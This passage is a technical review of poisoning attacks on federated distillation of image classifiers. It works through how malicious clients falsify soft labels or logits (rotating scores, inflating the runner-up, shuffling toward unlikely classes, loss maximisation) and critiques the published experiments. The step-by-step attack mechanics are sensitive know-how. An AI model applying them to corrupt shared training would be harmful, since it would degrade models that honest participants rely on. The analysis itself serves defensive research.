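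The wrong class's similarity to the true class matters when training stops early or when other evidence competes with the false label. For this photograph, an honest model's log-odds of cat over dog (the difference between the two logits) are 1.25, and its log-odds of cat over ship are 3.15. Suppose a student that has already learned the honest probabilities now trains without true labels on a soft label that puts all its probability on one wrong class. If that class is dog, the gap between cat and dog closes at a rate of 1.50 in the first step. If it is ship, the gap between cat and ship closes slightly faster, at 1.67. But the ship gap is two and a half times as large, so at these rates ship needs more than twice as many steps as dog to overtake cat.

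Other pictures are the main source of competing evidence. The last layer of a typical classifier computes each logit as zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ. Here h is the list of features that the earlier layers have extracted from the picture, wᵢ is the class's list of weights, and bᵢ is its bias. A training step of size η on the cat photograph changes the same logit for another picture, with features h′, by

η·(push on zᵢ)·(h·h′ + 1)

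This leaves out changes in the earlier layers, but it shows how the error spreads. A second tabby has similar features, so h·h′ is large and its dog logit also rises. A photograph of a ship has a much smaller h·h′, so its dog logit changes less. Training on falsely labelled cats therefore affects the student's outputs for correctly labelled cats and for cats outside the training set, while training on correctly labelled cats counteracts the error by updating the same weights. For most cats, the dog logit is closer to the cat logit than the ship logit is, so raising the dog logit by a given amount should cause more misclassifications than raising the ship logit by the same amount.

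Similarity between classes can also weaken the attack. Dogs share features with cats, so a false label that raises the probability of dog and lowers that of cat moves the logits of real dog pictures in the right direction. If the false label raises ship instead, it also raises the ship logit on those dog pictures, which adds errors in a second class. It isn't clear from the gradient alone which choice lowers the student's overall accuracy more.

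The 1 in the formula comes from the bias, which shifts by the same amount for all pictures. A wrong bias can cause many errors. Hinton and colleagues trained a student on soft labels for pictures of only 7s and 8s, and it misclassified 47.3% of all test digits. Lowering the biases of those two classes by 7.6 reduced the error rate to 13.2%. False labels that mark cats as dogs similarly give the dog class more than its share of the targets.

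The effect also depends on how consistent the false labels are across similar pictures. Roux and colleagues ran FedDistill with nine malicious clients out of 20 (α = 0.45). For each public picture, all nine put their whole probability on the same randomly chosen class. The server's accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9% on CINIC-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and from 87.7% to 84.6% on CIFAR-10. As with randomly permuted soft labels, the errors on similar pictures largely cancel.

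When the malicious clients instead assigned pictures of the same class to the same wrong class, accuracy fell about ten times as much on CINIC-10 and six times as much on CIFAR-10. That attack also always chose the least similar class, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistency.

### Averaging with honest predictions

In federated distillation, the student usually trains on an average of the clients' predictions, including any false ones. Suppose the honest clients all predict the usual 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 for the cat photograph, while a fraction α of the clients are malicious and put probability 1 on dog. The average is then 0.70(1 − α) for cat and 0.20(1 − α) + α for dog, so dog comes out ahead when α exceeds one third. If the malicious clients choose ship instead, α must exceed about 0.40, because the honest clients give ship less probability than dog.

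More generally, if the honest predictions put the true class ahead of the chosen wrong class by g, the wrong class becomes the top class in the average when α exceeds g/(1 + g). For a blurry picture to which honest clients assign cat 0.45, dog 0.40 and ship 0.02, the attackers need less than 5% of the clients to make dog the top class, but 30% to make ship the top class. For a picture to which honest clients assign cat 0.99 and dog 0.01, they need 49.5% to make dog the top class. An attack that raises the probabilities of similar classes should therefore do most of its damage on pictures where honest models are unsure.

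A student that also trains on true labels can still learn the right class when the averaged soft label favours the wrong one. With α = 0.45 and all the malicious probability on dog, the average for the ordinary cat photograph is dog 0.56 and cat 0.385. At T = 1, the student's best fit still favours cat unless β exceeds 5.7, or 12.3 if the malicious clients choose ship instead. FedDistill's server lacks this protection because its public pictures are unlabelled.

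When raw logits are averaged, a single malicious client can change the top label, however many honest clients there are. Suppose the honest clients' logit for cat is 4 higher than their logit for dog, and one client in ten is malicious. If that client sends +S for dog and −S for cat, the averaged gap is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 2S, which becomes negative once S exceeds 18, putting dog above cat. With one malicious client in a hundred, S has to exceed 198, but the client can send that value just as easily.

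*Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses scores of this kind, giving S to the runner-up class and −S to all others. Softmax never outputs a negative number, so the attack works only if the server accepts arbitrary scores.

Similarity makes little difference to such an attacker. For the cat photograph with one malicious client in ten, if that client sends +S for dog, dog becomes the top class in the average once S exceeds 5.6. For ship, S has to exceed 14.2. The attacker can send the larger number just as easily, unless the server limits the scores.

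True labels offer less protection here too, because a large S can put nearly all of the averaged target's probability on the false class. FedCache averages 16 related entries. If one of them is false and the honest gap is again 4, dog leads the average once S exceeds 30. When S reaches about 43, dog also becomes the student's best fit, despite the true label and a β of 1.5, provided the other classes have negligible probability.

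### A bound on the damage

When clients send probabilities, Roux and colleagues prove a limit on how far they can turn the server's training off course. Their proof uses the fact that the gradient depends on the target only through the difference between the student's probabilities and the target. Replacing the honest clients' average with the average of all clients therefore changes the gradient in proportion to the distance between the two averages. That distance is α times the distance between the honest and malicious clients' averages. Two probability vectors are never further apart than √2, the distance when each puts everything on a different class. This gives

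size of the gradient error ≤ C·α·(distance between honest and malicious averages) ≤ √2·C·α

C measures how strongly the server model's outputs respond to changes in its weights. It depends on the current weights and the public pictures, but not on what the clients send.

For the cat photograph, the distance is 1.07 if the malicious clients put all the probability on dog and 1.21 if they put it all on ship. Ship allows the larger disturbance by this measure, but dog changes the average's top answer with fewer malicious clients. Which false class is worse therefore depends partly on whether an attacker wants to distort training as much as possible or to change the top answer with as few clients as possible.

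The bound holds only if the server averages probability vectors and trains with either cross-entropy on softmax outputs or mean squared error. Roux and colleagues also assume throughout that α is below one half. They show that if the loss is also smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate, gradient descent on the corrupted targets reaches a point where the gradient of the honest loss has a limited size. After enough steps, the limit on its squared size is of the order of α²C².

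The theorem limits the size of a gradient, which is a weaker guarantee than the convergence to a neighbourhood of the honest solution that Roux and colleagues describe. It doesn't limit the distance between the two sets of weights or the number of wrong answers, and a model can have a small gradient and still be far from a good solution. Roux and colleagues also don't report a value for C. With nine malicious clients out of 20, the same bound applies to both the random labels, which lowered accuracy by about three points, and the consistent ones, which lowered it by many times as much.

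The theorem also covers only a fixed set of targets, whereas real clients send new predictions every round. Roux and colleagues restarted the server's model from scratch each round and trained it until it converged. When they kept the old weights instead, they couldn't reach high accuracy even with longer training. They attribute this to the clients' poor predictions in the early rounds, and cite earlier findings that inaccurate labels at the start of training can damage a model permanently, even if the labels later improve. False soft labels might therefore continue to harm a system that keeps its weights between rounds, even after the malicious client has left.

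The theorem doesn't cover averaging raw logits. Softmax still turns the averaged logits into a probability vector, so the target can move by at most √2. But a single client with a large enough S can move it almost that far, however small α is.

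## Attacks that raise the runner-up class

An attacker can change the top class in an average of clients' scores with the fewest malicious clients by raising the class that honest clients already rank second. Two attacks on federated distillation, FDLA and PCFDLA, do this. FDLA keeps the falsified scores at their normal size, while PCFDLA makes them as large as the attacker likes. Both attacks come from the same research group, but the group's two papers contradict each other on whether FDLA harms honest clients at all.

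### FDLA: rotating the scores

In Tang and colleagues' Federated Distillation Logits Attack (FDLA), the malicious client trains as usual, then rearranges each set of scores before uploading it. The top class gets the lowest score, and every other class gets the score of the class ranked just above it. For the cat photograph, this gives dog 0.70, deer 0.20, ship 0.07 and cat 0.03, the false soft label used in the earlier calculations.

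The upload contains the same numbers as an honest prediction in a different order, so their size doesn't reveal the attack. The rule uses only the model's own ranking, not the true label or a separate measure of which classes look alike. If the model ranks dog first and cat second for a picture of a cat, the rotation puts cat first and the falsified prediction is correct. This should be uncommon, because clients upload scores for pictures they have trained on, but it is more likely when their models are poor.

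Tang and colleagues attacked two systems, FD and FedCache. In FD, a single rotation changes the target for every cat image. In FedCache, the client rotates each image's target separately, so it may move one cat image towards dog and another towards deer.

### PCFDLA: one high score and the rest low

PCFDLA, the "peak-controlled" version, comes from the follow-up paper by Tang, Zhang and colleagues. It discards the model's scores and uses only the identity of the runner-up class. For the cat photograph, dog gets +S and every other class gets −S. The malicious client does not corrupt its own training, so it still has a working model to find the runner-up.

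The table shows how each attack changes the averaged soft label for the cat photograph when 30% of clients are malicious. The value S = 10 is illustrative. The last two columns give the best fit for a student that also trains on the true label, with T = 1 and FedCache's distillation weight of 1.5.

| Clients' predictions | Average: cat | Average: dog | Average: deer | Average: ship | Student: cat | Student: dog |
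|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 30% FDLA, server averages probabilities | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 30% FDLA, server averages logits | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 30% PCFDLA, server averages logits | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

FDLA makes the average less certain and, if the server averages logits, puts dog slightly ahead of cat. The student still easily predicts cat because the true label outweighs such a small lead. PCFDLA gives dog almost all the probability and changes the student's prediction.

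If the server averages probabilities, FDLA can't overturn a correct label on any picture in this setting. Dog overtakes cat in the student's best fit only if dog's probability in the averaged soft label exceeds cat's by more than 1/1.5, or 0.67. When the honest clients favour cat and 30% of clients are malicious, dog's lead can't exceed 0.30. The student could still do worse on new pictures, since a distorted soft label teaches it less, but this calculation doesn't suggest a large fall in accuracy.

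### The reason for choosing a plausible class

Tang and colleagues want the students to make believable mistakes. They argue that raising the probabilities of the classes most like the true one makes a model choose wrong but plausible answers more often, and with confidence. They support this argument with intuition and experiments but don't derive it from the loss. They describe the change as subtle.

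FDLA is a poor test of the idea because it does more than raise the runner-up. It also moves the true class to the bottom and gives every remaining wrong class a higher score. Tang and colleagues intend this last change to reduce accuracy further, but deer and ship then gain probability as well as dog. Swapping only the scores of cat and dog would test the effect of a similar class more directly. With 30% of clients malicious and the server averaging probabilities, the swap would raise dog to 0.35, the same as under FDLA, and lower cat to 0.55 instead of 0.50.

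### The results of the first paper

Tang and colleagues simulated 50 clients that exchanged predictions for 200 rounds. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits, and divided the pictures unevenly among the clients. Between 10% and 30% of the clients were malicious. In one comparison attack, these clients uploaded random scores between 0 and 1, and in another they uploaded only zeros. The table gives the average accuracy of the clients' models in per cent.

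| Dataset and system | Malicious clients | No attack | Random scores | All zeros | FDLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FD | 10% | 52.53 | 48.99 | 50.56 | 49.04 |
| | 20% | | 44.94 | 45.84 | 44.82 |
| | 30% | | 40.72 | 41.20 | 39.60 |
| CIFAR-10, FedCache | 10% | 52.87 | 47.31 | 48.72 | 47.39 |
| | 20% | | 43.46 | 45.12 | 43.03 |
| | 30% | | 39.29 | 40.25 | 38.60 |
| SVHN, FD | 10% | 78.71 | 70.81 | 72.35 | 71.11 |
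| | 20% | | 65.64 | 65.78 | 65.30 |
| | 30% | | 59.90 | 55.36 | 58.20 |
| SVHN, FedCache | 10% | 46.35 | 41.94 | 42.90 | 41.23 |
| | 20% | | 39.29 | 39.89 | 38.53 |
| | 30% | | 36.91 | 36.33 | 34.43 |

FDLA gave the lowest accuracy in eight of the twelve rows. It lowered accuracy only slightly more than random scores did, by about 0.7 points on average and never by more than 2.5. On SVHN with FD, uploading zeros lowered accuracy more on average than FDLA did. Tang and colleagues report a single figure for each case and no measure of variation between runs, so gaps of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

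FDLA did better in further tests on SVHN with FedCache and 20% malicious clients. Tang and colleagues varied the number of clients from 20 to 200, the unevenness of the data, and whether all clients used the same kind of model. FDLA gave the lowest accuracy in all six settings, up to 3.1 points lower than random scores did. The researchers take this as evidence that the attack is robust.

Raising the runner-up class therefore explains little of the damage in this paper. On CIFAR-10 with FD and 30% malicious clients, random scores caused a drop of 11.8 points and FDLA caused a drop of 12.9. If both figures measured harm to honest clients, choosing a plausible wrong class would account for about one point of FDLA's drop.

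### The conflicting results of the second paper

Tang, Zhang and colleagues noted that the first paper hadn't examined how FDLA affects participants with different identities, or how much the stage of the exchange at which falsification happens matters. They tested PCFDLA on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CINIC-10 and reported accuracy for honest clients separately.

Honest clients scored 56.08% without an attack and 41.15% under PCFDLA, a loss of about 15 points. Under FDLA they scored 57.82%, about 1.7 points more than without an attack. This gain could be chance, or the mild softening of the targets could have helped. FDLA did not produce the kind of drop reported in the first paper.

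Including the malicious clients in the first paper's averages would not be enough to explain the papers' different results, because the second paper found FDLA and random scores almost harmless even when it averaged over all clients. Malicious clients would lower an average substantially only if their own models had also become much worse.

### What could have caused the first paper's drops

The all-zero attack, with 30% of the clients uploading zeros, lowered SVHN accuracy under FD from 78.71% to 55.36%, the lowest of the 30% results in that setting. Yet this attack shouldn't be able to mislead the student, because it keeps the classes in the same order. The server's average for every class is 0.7 times what the honest clients alone would give. When the server averages logits, this has the same effect as raising the temperature to about 1.4. When it averages probabilities, the soft label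 pushes the student in the same direction, but 30% less strongly.

Random scores between 0 and 1 should also change the order of the classes very little. Averaged over many malicious clients, they add roughly the same amount to every class, which makes the soft label flatter and noisier without consistently favouring one wrong answer.

The drops in the first paper do fit a simple calculation. If the attacks leave the honest clients' models unharmed, and the malicious clients' own models do no better than guessing among ten classes, the average accuracy is (1 − α) times the accuracy without an attack, plus α times 10%. The table compares this calculation with the range Tang and colleagues reported for their three attacks.

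| Dataset and system | 10% malicious: calculated | 10%: reported | 20% malicious: calculated | 20%: reported | 30% malicious: calculated | 30%: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FD | 48.3 | 49.0–50.6 | 44.0 | 44.8–45.8 | 39.8 | 39.6–41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, FedCache | 48.6 | 47.3–48.7 | 44.3 | 43.0–45.1 | 40.0 | 38.6–40.3 |
| SVHN, FD | 71.8 | 70.8–72.4 | 65.0 | 65.3–65.8 | 58.1 | 55.4–59.9 |
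| SVHN, FedCache | 42.7 | 41.2–42.9 | 39.1 | 38.5–39.9 | 35.4 | 34.4–36.9 |

All 36 reported results are within 2.8 points of the calculated value. The average accuracy of the malicious clients' models, inferred from these results, is 10.2%, almost exactly the rate for guessing.

The additional tests with 20% malicious clients show the same pattern. FDLA removed between 17% and 22% of the original accuracy regardless of the number of clients, the type of model or the distribution of the data. Tang and colleagues interpret this stability as a sign that the attack is robust, but the loss would also be stable if one fifth of the models in the average had simply failed.

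This evidence is circumstantial, and the procedure in the first paper doesn't explain why those models would fail, because in its algorithm malicious clients update their models exactly as honest ones do and falsify only the upload. The simulation's code might also have used the falsified scores to train the malicious clients' own models, or to measure their accuracy. The second paper's attackers avoid the first problem by keeping their own training clean, which would fit that paper's finding that FDLA barely changes the average over all clients. Neither paper tests this explanation.

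If the explanation is right, the first paper provides little evidence about harm to honest clients. FDLA may still do some harm, since its results with FedCache are consistently below the calculated values, by about 0.5 to 2.7 points including the additional tests. That would be a modest effect, more consistent with the cat calculation than a loss of 13 or 20 points would be.

### Where the misclassified cats went

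Both papers also report how the attacked models classified cats. This tests the role of similarity more directly than overall accuracy does, because an attack that works by raising the most similar class should make the models classify cats mainly as dogs.

Tang and colleagues trained 50 clients with FedCache for 60 rounds and tested all the clients' models on CIFAR-10's cat pictures. Without an attack, the models answered "cat" only 1.09 times as often as "dog". The FDLA attack lowered this ratio to 1.02, made "cat" answers less frequent, and increased unrelated answers such as "car" and "ship".

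The fall from 1.09 to 1.02 is small, and the ratio was already close to one. It also doesn't show that more cats were classified as dogs, because the ratio falls whenever correct answers decline faster than "dog" answers. The extra "car" and "ship" answers suggest more general damage. FDLA raises the scores of unlikely classes a little, but malfunctioning models would also spread their mistakes over unrelated classes. Without the same counts for random scores or zeros, there is no way to separate the effect of FDLA's ranking from the effect of having bad models among the 50.

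PCFDLA had a much larger effect, but the class that gained was deer, which was unexpected because the usual wrong answer for a cat in the first paper was dog. When 50 models each classified 1,000 cats, the number of deer answers rose from 5,014 (10%) to 10,620 (21%).

One possible reason is that malicious clients use their own models to find the runner-up. The clients hold uneven data, so a client with many deer images and few dog images may have a model that ranks deer second for cats. The runner-up then reflects the client's data as much as what a cat looks like.

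False labels on other animals could also have contributed. If deer is often the runner-up for horses or birds, PCFDLA raises the model's bias for deer, which also raises the deer logit on cats. The model could then classify cats as deer even though the attackers had chosen dog for most of them. Counting how often the malicious clients chose each class for a cat would help distinguish the two explanations.

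The deer result still fits a broad form of the similarity argument, since cats and deer are both animals and look more alike than cats and ships. But it doesn't support the narrower claim that PCFDLA works by strengthening the confusion that is already most common in honest models.

### The missing comparison

PCFDLA differs from FDLA in the size of the scores it uploads, even when both give the same class the highest score. Unlike the random attack, PCFDLA chooses the class deliberately, and it also uses larger scores. Neither paper includes a baseline that puts the same +S on a randomly chosen class and −S on the others. The second paper therefore shows that PCFDLA is more harmful than FDLA, but it can't show that choosing the runner-up contributes to the harm.

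The available results suggest that large scores cause the damage. Random scores and FDLA were both almost harmless, even though only FDLA chooses a plausible class. Accuracy fell sharply only with PCFDLA, whose large scores can dominate the mean.

The cat photograph also suggests that the choice of class matters only within a limited range of S. With 30% malicious clients, raw logits and a distillation weight of 1.5, dog, the runner-up, becomes the student's top answer once S exceeds about 4.3. If the attackers choose ship, an unlikely class, S has to exceed about 6.7. Between these values, only raising the runner-up changes the student's answer. Above 6.7, raising either class changes the answer for this photograph, although the two attacks may affect other pictures differently.

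A fair comparison would need to control for how often the attackers raise the same class. If each of the 15 malicious clients, out of 50 in total, chose a class at random, their large scores would be spread over many classes and would partly cancel in the average. PCFDLA's attackers raise the same class more often if their models tend to rank the same class second. The comparison attack should therefore have all malicious clients use the same randomly chosen class.

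The test should also control whether the error is consistent across pictures. When Roux and colleagues drew a new random class for each picture, the errors largely cancelled. For PCFDLA, one version could draw a new class for every picture, and another could assign each true class a fixed wrong one, such as ship for every cat. If the fixed version did as much damage as PCFDLA, consistency and large scores would be enough to explain the result.

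Choosing the runner-up could also help malicious clients that can't communicate choose the same target, which they need to do if their false scores are to add up. Some classes look alike, so models trained on different pictures should often confuse the same ones and have the same runner-up. This would help the attackers even if students learned to mistake cats for ships as easily as for dogs. Neither paper tests this.

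### Later attacks on shared predictions

Later work on falsified predictions hasn't settled what the choice of class contributes. *SVAFD* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with FDLA and PCFDLA, cites both attacks and presents a defence for federated distillation. It tests the defence with FD, FedCache and two other systems against eight poisoning attacks on data, models and logits. It doesn't specify whether FDLA or PCFDLA is among the eight, so its results can't resolve the conflict between the earlier papers.

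Other attacks falsify scores for different purposes. In *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024) collect local logits and build a table for shuffling their elements to maximise information entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Knowledge Distillation-Based Federated Learning* describes an attack that uses falsified logits to plant a backdoor in the shared model. In the backdoor attack, the attacker's goal determines which class to raise, whether or not it resembles the true class.

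### Runner-up and unlikely classes at equal strength

*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing comparison. In its setting, a server sends the same input to several clients' models and combines their predictions. Malicious clients can return any valid probability vector, so no attack can do better than another just by using larger numbers. No student trains on the result, so the experiments measure how well each attack changes the combined prediction, not what a student would learn from it.

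One attack targets the second most probable class in the combined prediction. In a weaker version, each malicious client targets the runner-up from its own model. Roux and colleagues introduced two further attacks, which choose the least likely class or the least similar one. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the server takes the plain mean. The last three rows use data divided more unevenly among the clients. AG-News is a collection of news articles sorted by topic.

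| Dataset | Malicious clients | Combined runner-up | Own runner-up | Least likely | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 17 | 42.7 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 of 17 | 56.0 | 72.8 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| AG-News | 4 of 17 | 72.6 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100, more uneven | 3 of 10 | 44.3 | 63.2 | 42.5 | 42.2 |
| CIFAR-100, more uneven | 4 of 17 | 44.5 | 69.1 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
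| CIFAR-100, more uneven | 5 of 25 | 40.1 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 59.4 |

Choosing the combined runner-up did the most damage of the four attacks in five of the six settings, often by more than ten points. This is consistent with the earlier calculations, which suggested that a plausible wrong class is usually the better choice for changing an average when scores are bounded and the attacker has good information.

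The exception is the setting with the highest share of malicious clients, 30%. Attackers there can replace the top class with an improbable one whenever the honest average gives the top class less than about 0.43. On a hard task with 100 classes and uneven data, many averages may be that uncertain. Raising the runner-up also has a disadvantage when the honest average is wrong, because the runner-up is more likely than an improbable class to be correct, in which case the attack corrects the answer.

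FDLA and PCFDLA resemble the weaker version, since their clients also rely on their own models. Of the four choices, targeting the runner-up from each attacker's own model did the least damage in every row of the table. On CIFAR-10, it left accuracy 17 points higher than targeting the combined runner-up. Individual models evidently differ enough in their second-best class that attackers lose much of their advantage by relying on their own.

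That comparison favours the attacks on unlikely classes, because they use the honest clients' combined predictions and the weaker runner-up attack does not. It therefore doesn't show that an attacker with only its own model should choose an unlikely class. It suggests that the runner-up is a strong choice mainly for attackers who know how the other clients' predictions combine, and neither FDLA nor PCFDLA requires that knowledge.

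## Attacks that raise the least similar class

A cat looks somewhat like a dog, so a false label that raises the probability of "dog" for a cat image mostly exaggerates a real resemblance, while one that raises "ship" teaches a resemblance that doesn't exist. Yu et al. and Roux et al. built attacks of the second kind. These do a lot of damage when the server takes a plain average, but it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from choosing an unlikely class.

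### Shuffling and scaling the scores

Yu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls fewer than half of the clients and knows nothing about the honest clients' predictions. The attacker does have the public pictures and their labels, which are enough to prepare a "shuffle table" for each class in advance:

1. The attacker trains a classifier on public pictures and averages its logits over all pictures of one class, such as handwritten 9s. Averaging evens out the classifier's mistakes on individual pictures.
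2. A standard clustering method, k-means, sorts the ten averaged scores into three groups: the most likely classes, the likely ones and the least likely. For a 9, the first group should include 7, which has a similar shape.
3. The attacker makes 500 random swaps of scores between groups, undoing any swap that doesn't leave the groups more mixed.
4. The attacker moves the highest score to the class that originally had the lowest.
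5. During the attack, the malicious clients apply this rearrangement to their logits for every 9, then multiply all the logits by a scaling factor greater than 1.

Step 3 measures mixing by entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the share of a group's scores that came from each of the original groups. The entropy is zero before the first swap. If the groups have three, three and four classes, the total entropy can reach about 4.67 bits, which happens when every new group contains scores from all three original groups. Many rearrangements reach that total, so what happens to the runner-up is largely random. Only step 4 determines which class gets the highest score.

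When attackers scale their logits, the scores of the classes they did not exchange still affect which class leads. Suppose the server averages logits, and 30% of clients exchange the logits of cat and ship for the cat photograph and multiply all their logits by the same factor. Dog takes the lead in the average when the factor passes 1.54, because scaling raises dog's score too. Ship overtakes dog only when the factor passes 3.55. If the attackers also exchange the logits of dog and deer, ship takes the lead at 2.33 and dog never does.

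### Why negating the scores isn't enough

A simpler attack would multiply every logit by −1, which makes the least likely class the most likely. Yu and colleagues reject this attack using an example in which four classes, A to D, have scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.9 and −0.8. Negating the scores gives −0.9, −0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. C is now the top class, but the scores within each pair, A and B or C and D, are still close, and the two pairs are as far apart as before. A student could still learn from these scores that A resembles B and C resembles D.

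To measure how much an attack disturbs such relations, they define the distance from class i to class j as

sᵢⱼ = |eᵢ − eⱼ| / Σₖ |eᵢ − eₖ|

where eᵢ is the score of class i. In the example, A's distances are 0.03 to B, 0.50 to C and 0.47 to D. The relation-distance score of an attack is the sum of |sᵢⱼ − s′ᵢⱼ| over all pairs, where s′ is the distance after the attack. Negation scores exactly zero.

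Applying the formula to the logits of the cat photograph gives the following scores.

| Change to the prediction | Top class | Relation-distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Negate every logit | ship | 0 |
| Exchange cat and dog | dog | 1.46 |
| Exchange cat and ship | ship | 1.80 |
| Rotate the scores, as in FDLA | dog | 1.89 |
| Put all the probability on cat | cat | 3.54 |
| Put all the probability on ship | ship | 4.15 |
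| Put all the probability on dog | dog | 4.72 |

The score is a poor measure of harm. Replacing the soft label with a correct hard label scores almost twice as high as exchanging cat and ship, because a hard label removes every distinction among the wrong classes. The score also isn't consistently higher for unlikely targets, and scaling doesn't change it because a common factor cancels out of the fraction.

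Yu and colleagues add a second score for the position of the top class. It multiplies the rise in the new top class's logit by that class's original distance from the old top class. Exchanging cat and dog gives a score of 0.23, and exchanging cat and ship gives 1.48. The score is higher for dissimilar classes only because the formula counts more distant mistakes as worse, so it isn't evidence that students suffer more from them.

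### Tests on handwritten digits

Yu and colleagues tested the attack only on MNIST, over ten rounds and with 10% to 30% of clients malicious. They tested it against FedMD, DS-FL and FedDF. In DS-FL, the server applies softmax to the averaged logits before sending them back. In FedDF, the server trains its own model on the averaged predictions of the clients' models.

They compared the attack with label flipping and with a "naive" attack that adds a large vector to the honest predictions. To make the comparison fairer, they limited that vector to the same range of values as their scaled logits. With 30% of clients malicious, shuffling and scaling did more damage than the other attacks in all three systems. DS-FL withstood 10% and 20% malicious clients, which they attribute to its built-in step that reduces the entropy of the averaged predictions.

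FedDF lost the least accuracy, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its use of softmax and to distillation taking place on the server. But in their outline of FedDF, clients upload model weights and the server computes the logits from them, so a malicious client has no logits to falsify. The paper doesn't explain how the shuffled scores entered the system, so it is unclear what the FedDF result shows about this attack.

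The experiments don't separate the effect of the chosen class from the effects of the rest of the attack. The shuffle table rearranges the scores for every 9 in the same way, so the false labels are consistent across pictures, and scaling gives them extra weight in the average. Either the consistency or the scaling could cause much of the damage. A version that kept the scaling and the fixed tables but moved the highest score to the second most likely class would have shown whether the least likely class was a better choice.

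### LMA and CPA

Roux and colleagues designed two attacks for FedDistill, where clients can upload only probabilities. In both, every malicious client puts probability 1 on the same wrong class for a given picture. The attacks differ in how they choose that class.

The server's model is meant to match the honest clients' average prediction, but the server can train it only on the average of all clients' predictions. The Loss Maximization Attack (LMA) maximizes the difference between these two averages, as measured by the server's loss. Roux and colleagues prove that the malicious clients can do this by putting all their probability on the class with the lowest probability in the honest clients' average.

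With mean squared error, the reason is easy to see. If y is the honest average, its squared distance from a prediction with everything on class i is

Σⱼ yⱼ² − 2yᵢ + 1

Only yᵢ depends on the attacker's choice, so the smallest yᵢ gives the greatest distance. It also gives the greatest cross-entropy. For the cat photograph with 45% of clients malicious, the cross-entropy between the honest average and the overall average is 0.86 without an attack, 1.14 if the attackers choose dog, 1.28 if they choose deer and 1.36 if they choose ship.

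LMA is provably optimal for distorting the training target, but that doesn't mean it causes the most wrong answers. In the earlier calculation for the cat photograph, raising ship distorts the average more, but it takes fewer malicious clients to make dog the top class.

The Class Prior Attack (CPA) uses similarities between classes instead of the ranking for a single picture. Roux and colleagues run a pre-trained model on the public pictures and compute the covariance between its probabilities for each pair of classes:

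Cᵢⱼ = average of (qᵢ − q̄ᵢ)(qⱼ − q̄ⱼ)

Here q̄ᵢ is the average probability of class i over all the pictures. The covariance is higher when the model tends to give probability to both classes on the same pictures. If the honest clients' average gives cat the highest probability, CPA assigns all the probability to the class with the lowest covariance with cat.

Covariance is better at identifying similar classes than at ranking dissimilar ones. With ten equally common classes and a model that always puts all its probability on one class, every pair has a covariance of −0.01. If the model instead assigns cat images probabilities of 0.70 for cat and 0.20 for dog, and the reverse for dog images, the covariance of cat and dog rises to about +0.018. Classes that the model never confuses with cat stay close to −0.01. Small differences in how often the model predicts each class may determine which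 of these has the lowest covariance, so the class CPA targets is clearly unlike a cat but may not be the one that looks least like a cat.

Both attacks need the honest clients' predictions, and CPA also needs the pre-trained model. Roux and colleagues say that access to such a model is unrealistic and that they used it to find out how effective CPA could be at best. They suggest that attackers could instead use the server's model from earlier rounds or their own knowledge of the classes.

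A malicious client could easily obtain the server's model, since FedDistill sends it to every client. CPA may also depend less than LMA on seeing the honest predictions. It needs only their top class, which the client's own model will usually predict correctly. LMA needs their least likely class, which may be harder to identify because several classes may have almost no probability.

### Results without a defence

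The main experiments ran for ten rounds with 20 clients that had similar data, nine of them malicious. The baseline is the shared random class described earlier. The table gives the server's final accuracy in per cent under plain averaging, with the standard deviation over two runs.

| Attack | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 ± 0.1 | 87.7 ± 1.2 |
| Shared random class | 76.9 ± 0.4 | 84.6 ± 0.1 |
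| LMA | 54.6 ± 1.2 | 73.4 ± 8.6 |
| CPA | 45.9 ± 0.4 | 68.4 ± 0.8 |

LMA also lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 41.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 69.0% to 40.3% on Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs in 14 classes.

A random wrong class should become the top class in the averaged label about as often as the least likely class does, but raising it has only a small effect. The damage therefore doesn't depend only on how many averaged labels are wrong. Random errors largely cancel across similar pictures.

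The same effect could explain why CPA did more damage than LMA. CPA gives the same wrong class to every picture that the honest clients consider a cat. LMA chooses separately for each picture, so it may pick ship for one cat and truck for another. CPA's larger effect therefore doesn't show that similarity over a whole dataset is a better guide than the ranking for each picture.

On CIFAR-10, CPA's five-point lead over LMA could also be chance, because LMA's standard deviation of 8.6 means its two runs ended at least 12 points apart. The CINIC-10 results varied much less, although they too come from only two runs. In Roux and colleagues' chart for CIFAR-10, CPA had a stronger effect in the early rounds, but the two attacks ended at similar accuracy.

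### Similar and dissimilar targets compared

The five attacks differ in so many ways that their results can't be compared directly.

| Attack | Class raised | What the client uploads | Information the attacker uses | Largest share of malicious clients in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDLA | Runner-up for the picture | Its own scores, rotated | Its own model | 30% |
| PCFDLA | Runner-up for the picture | One high score, the rest low | Its own model | 30% |
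| Shuffle and scale | Least likely for the class | Rearranged and enlarged logits | Labelled public pictures and a classifier trained on them | 30% |
| LMA | Least likely for the picture | Probability 1 on one class | Honest predictions | 45% |
| CPA | Least similar to the predicted class | Probability 1 on one class | Honest predictions and a pre-trained model | 45% |

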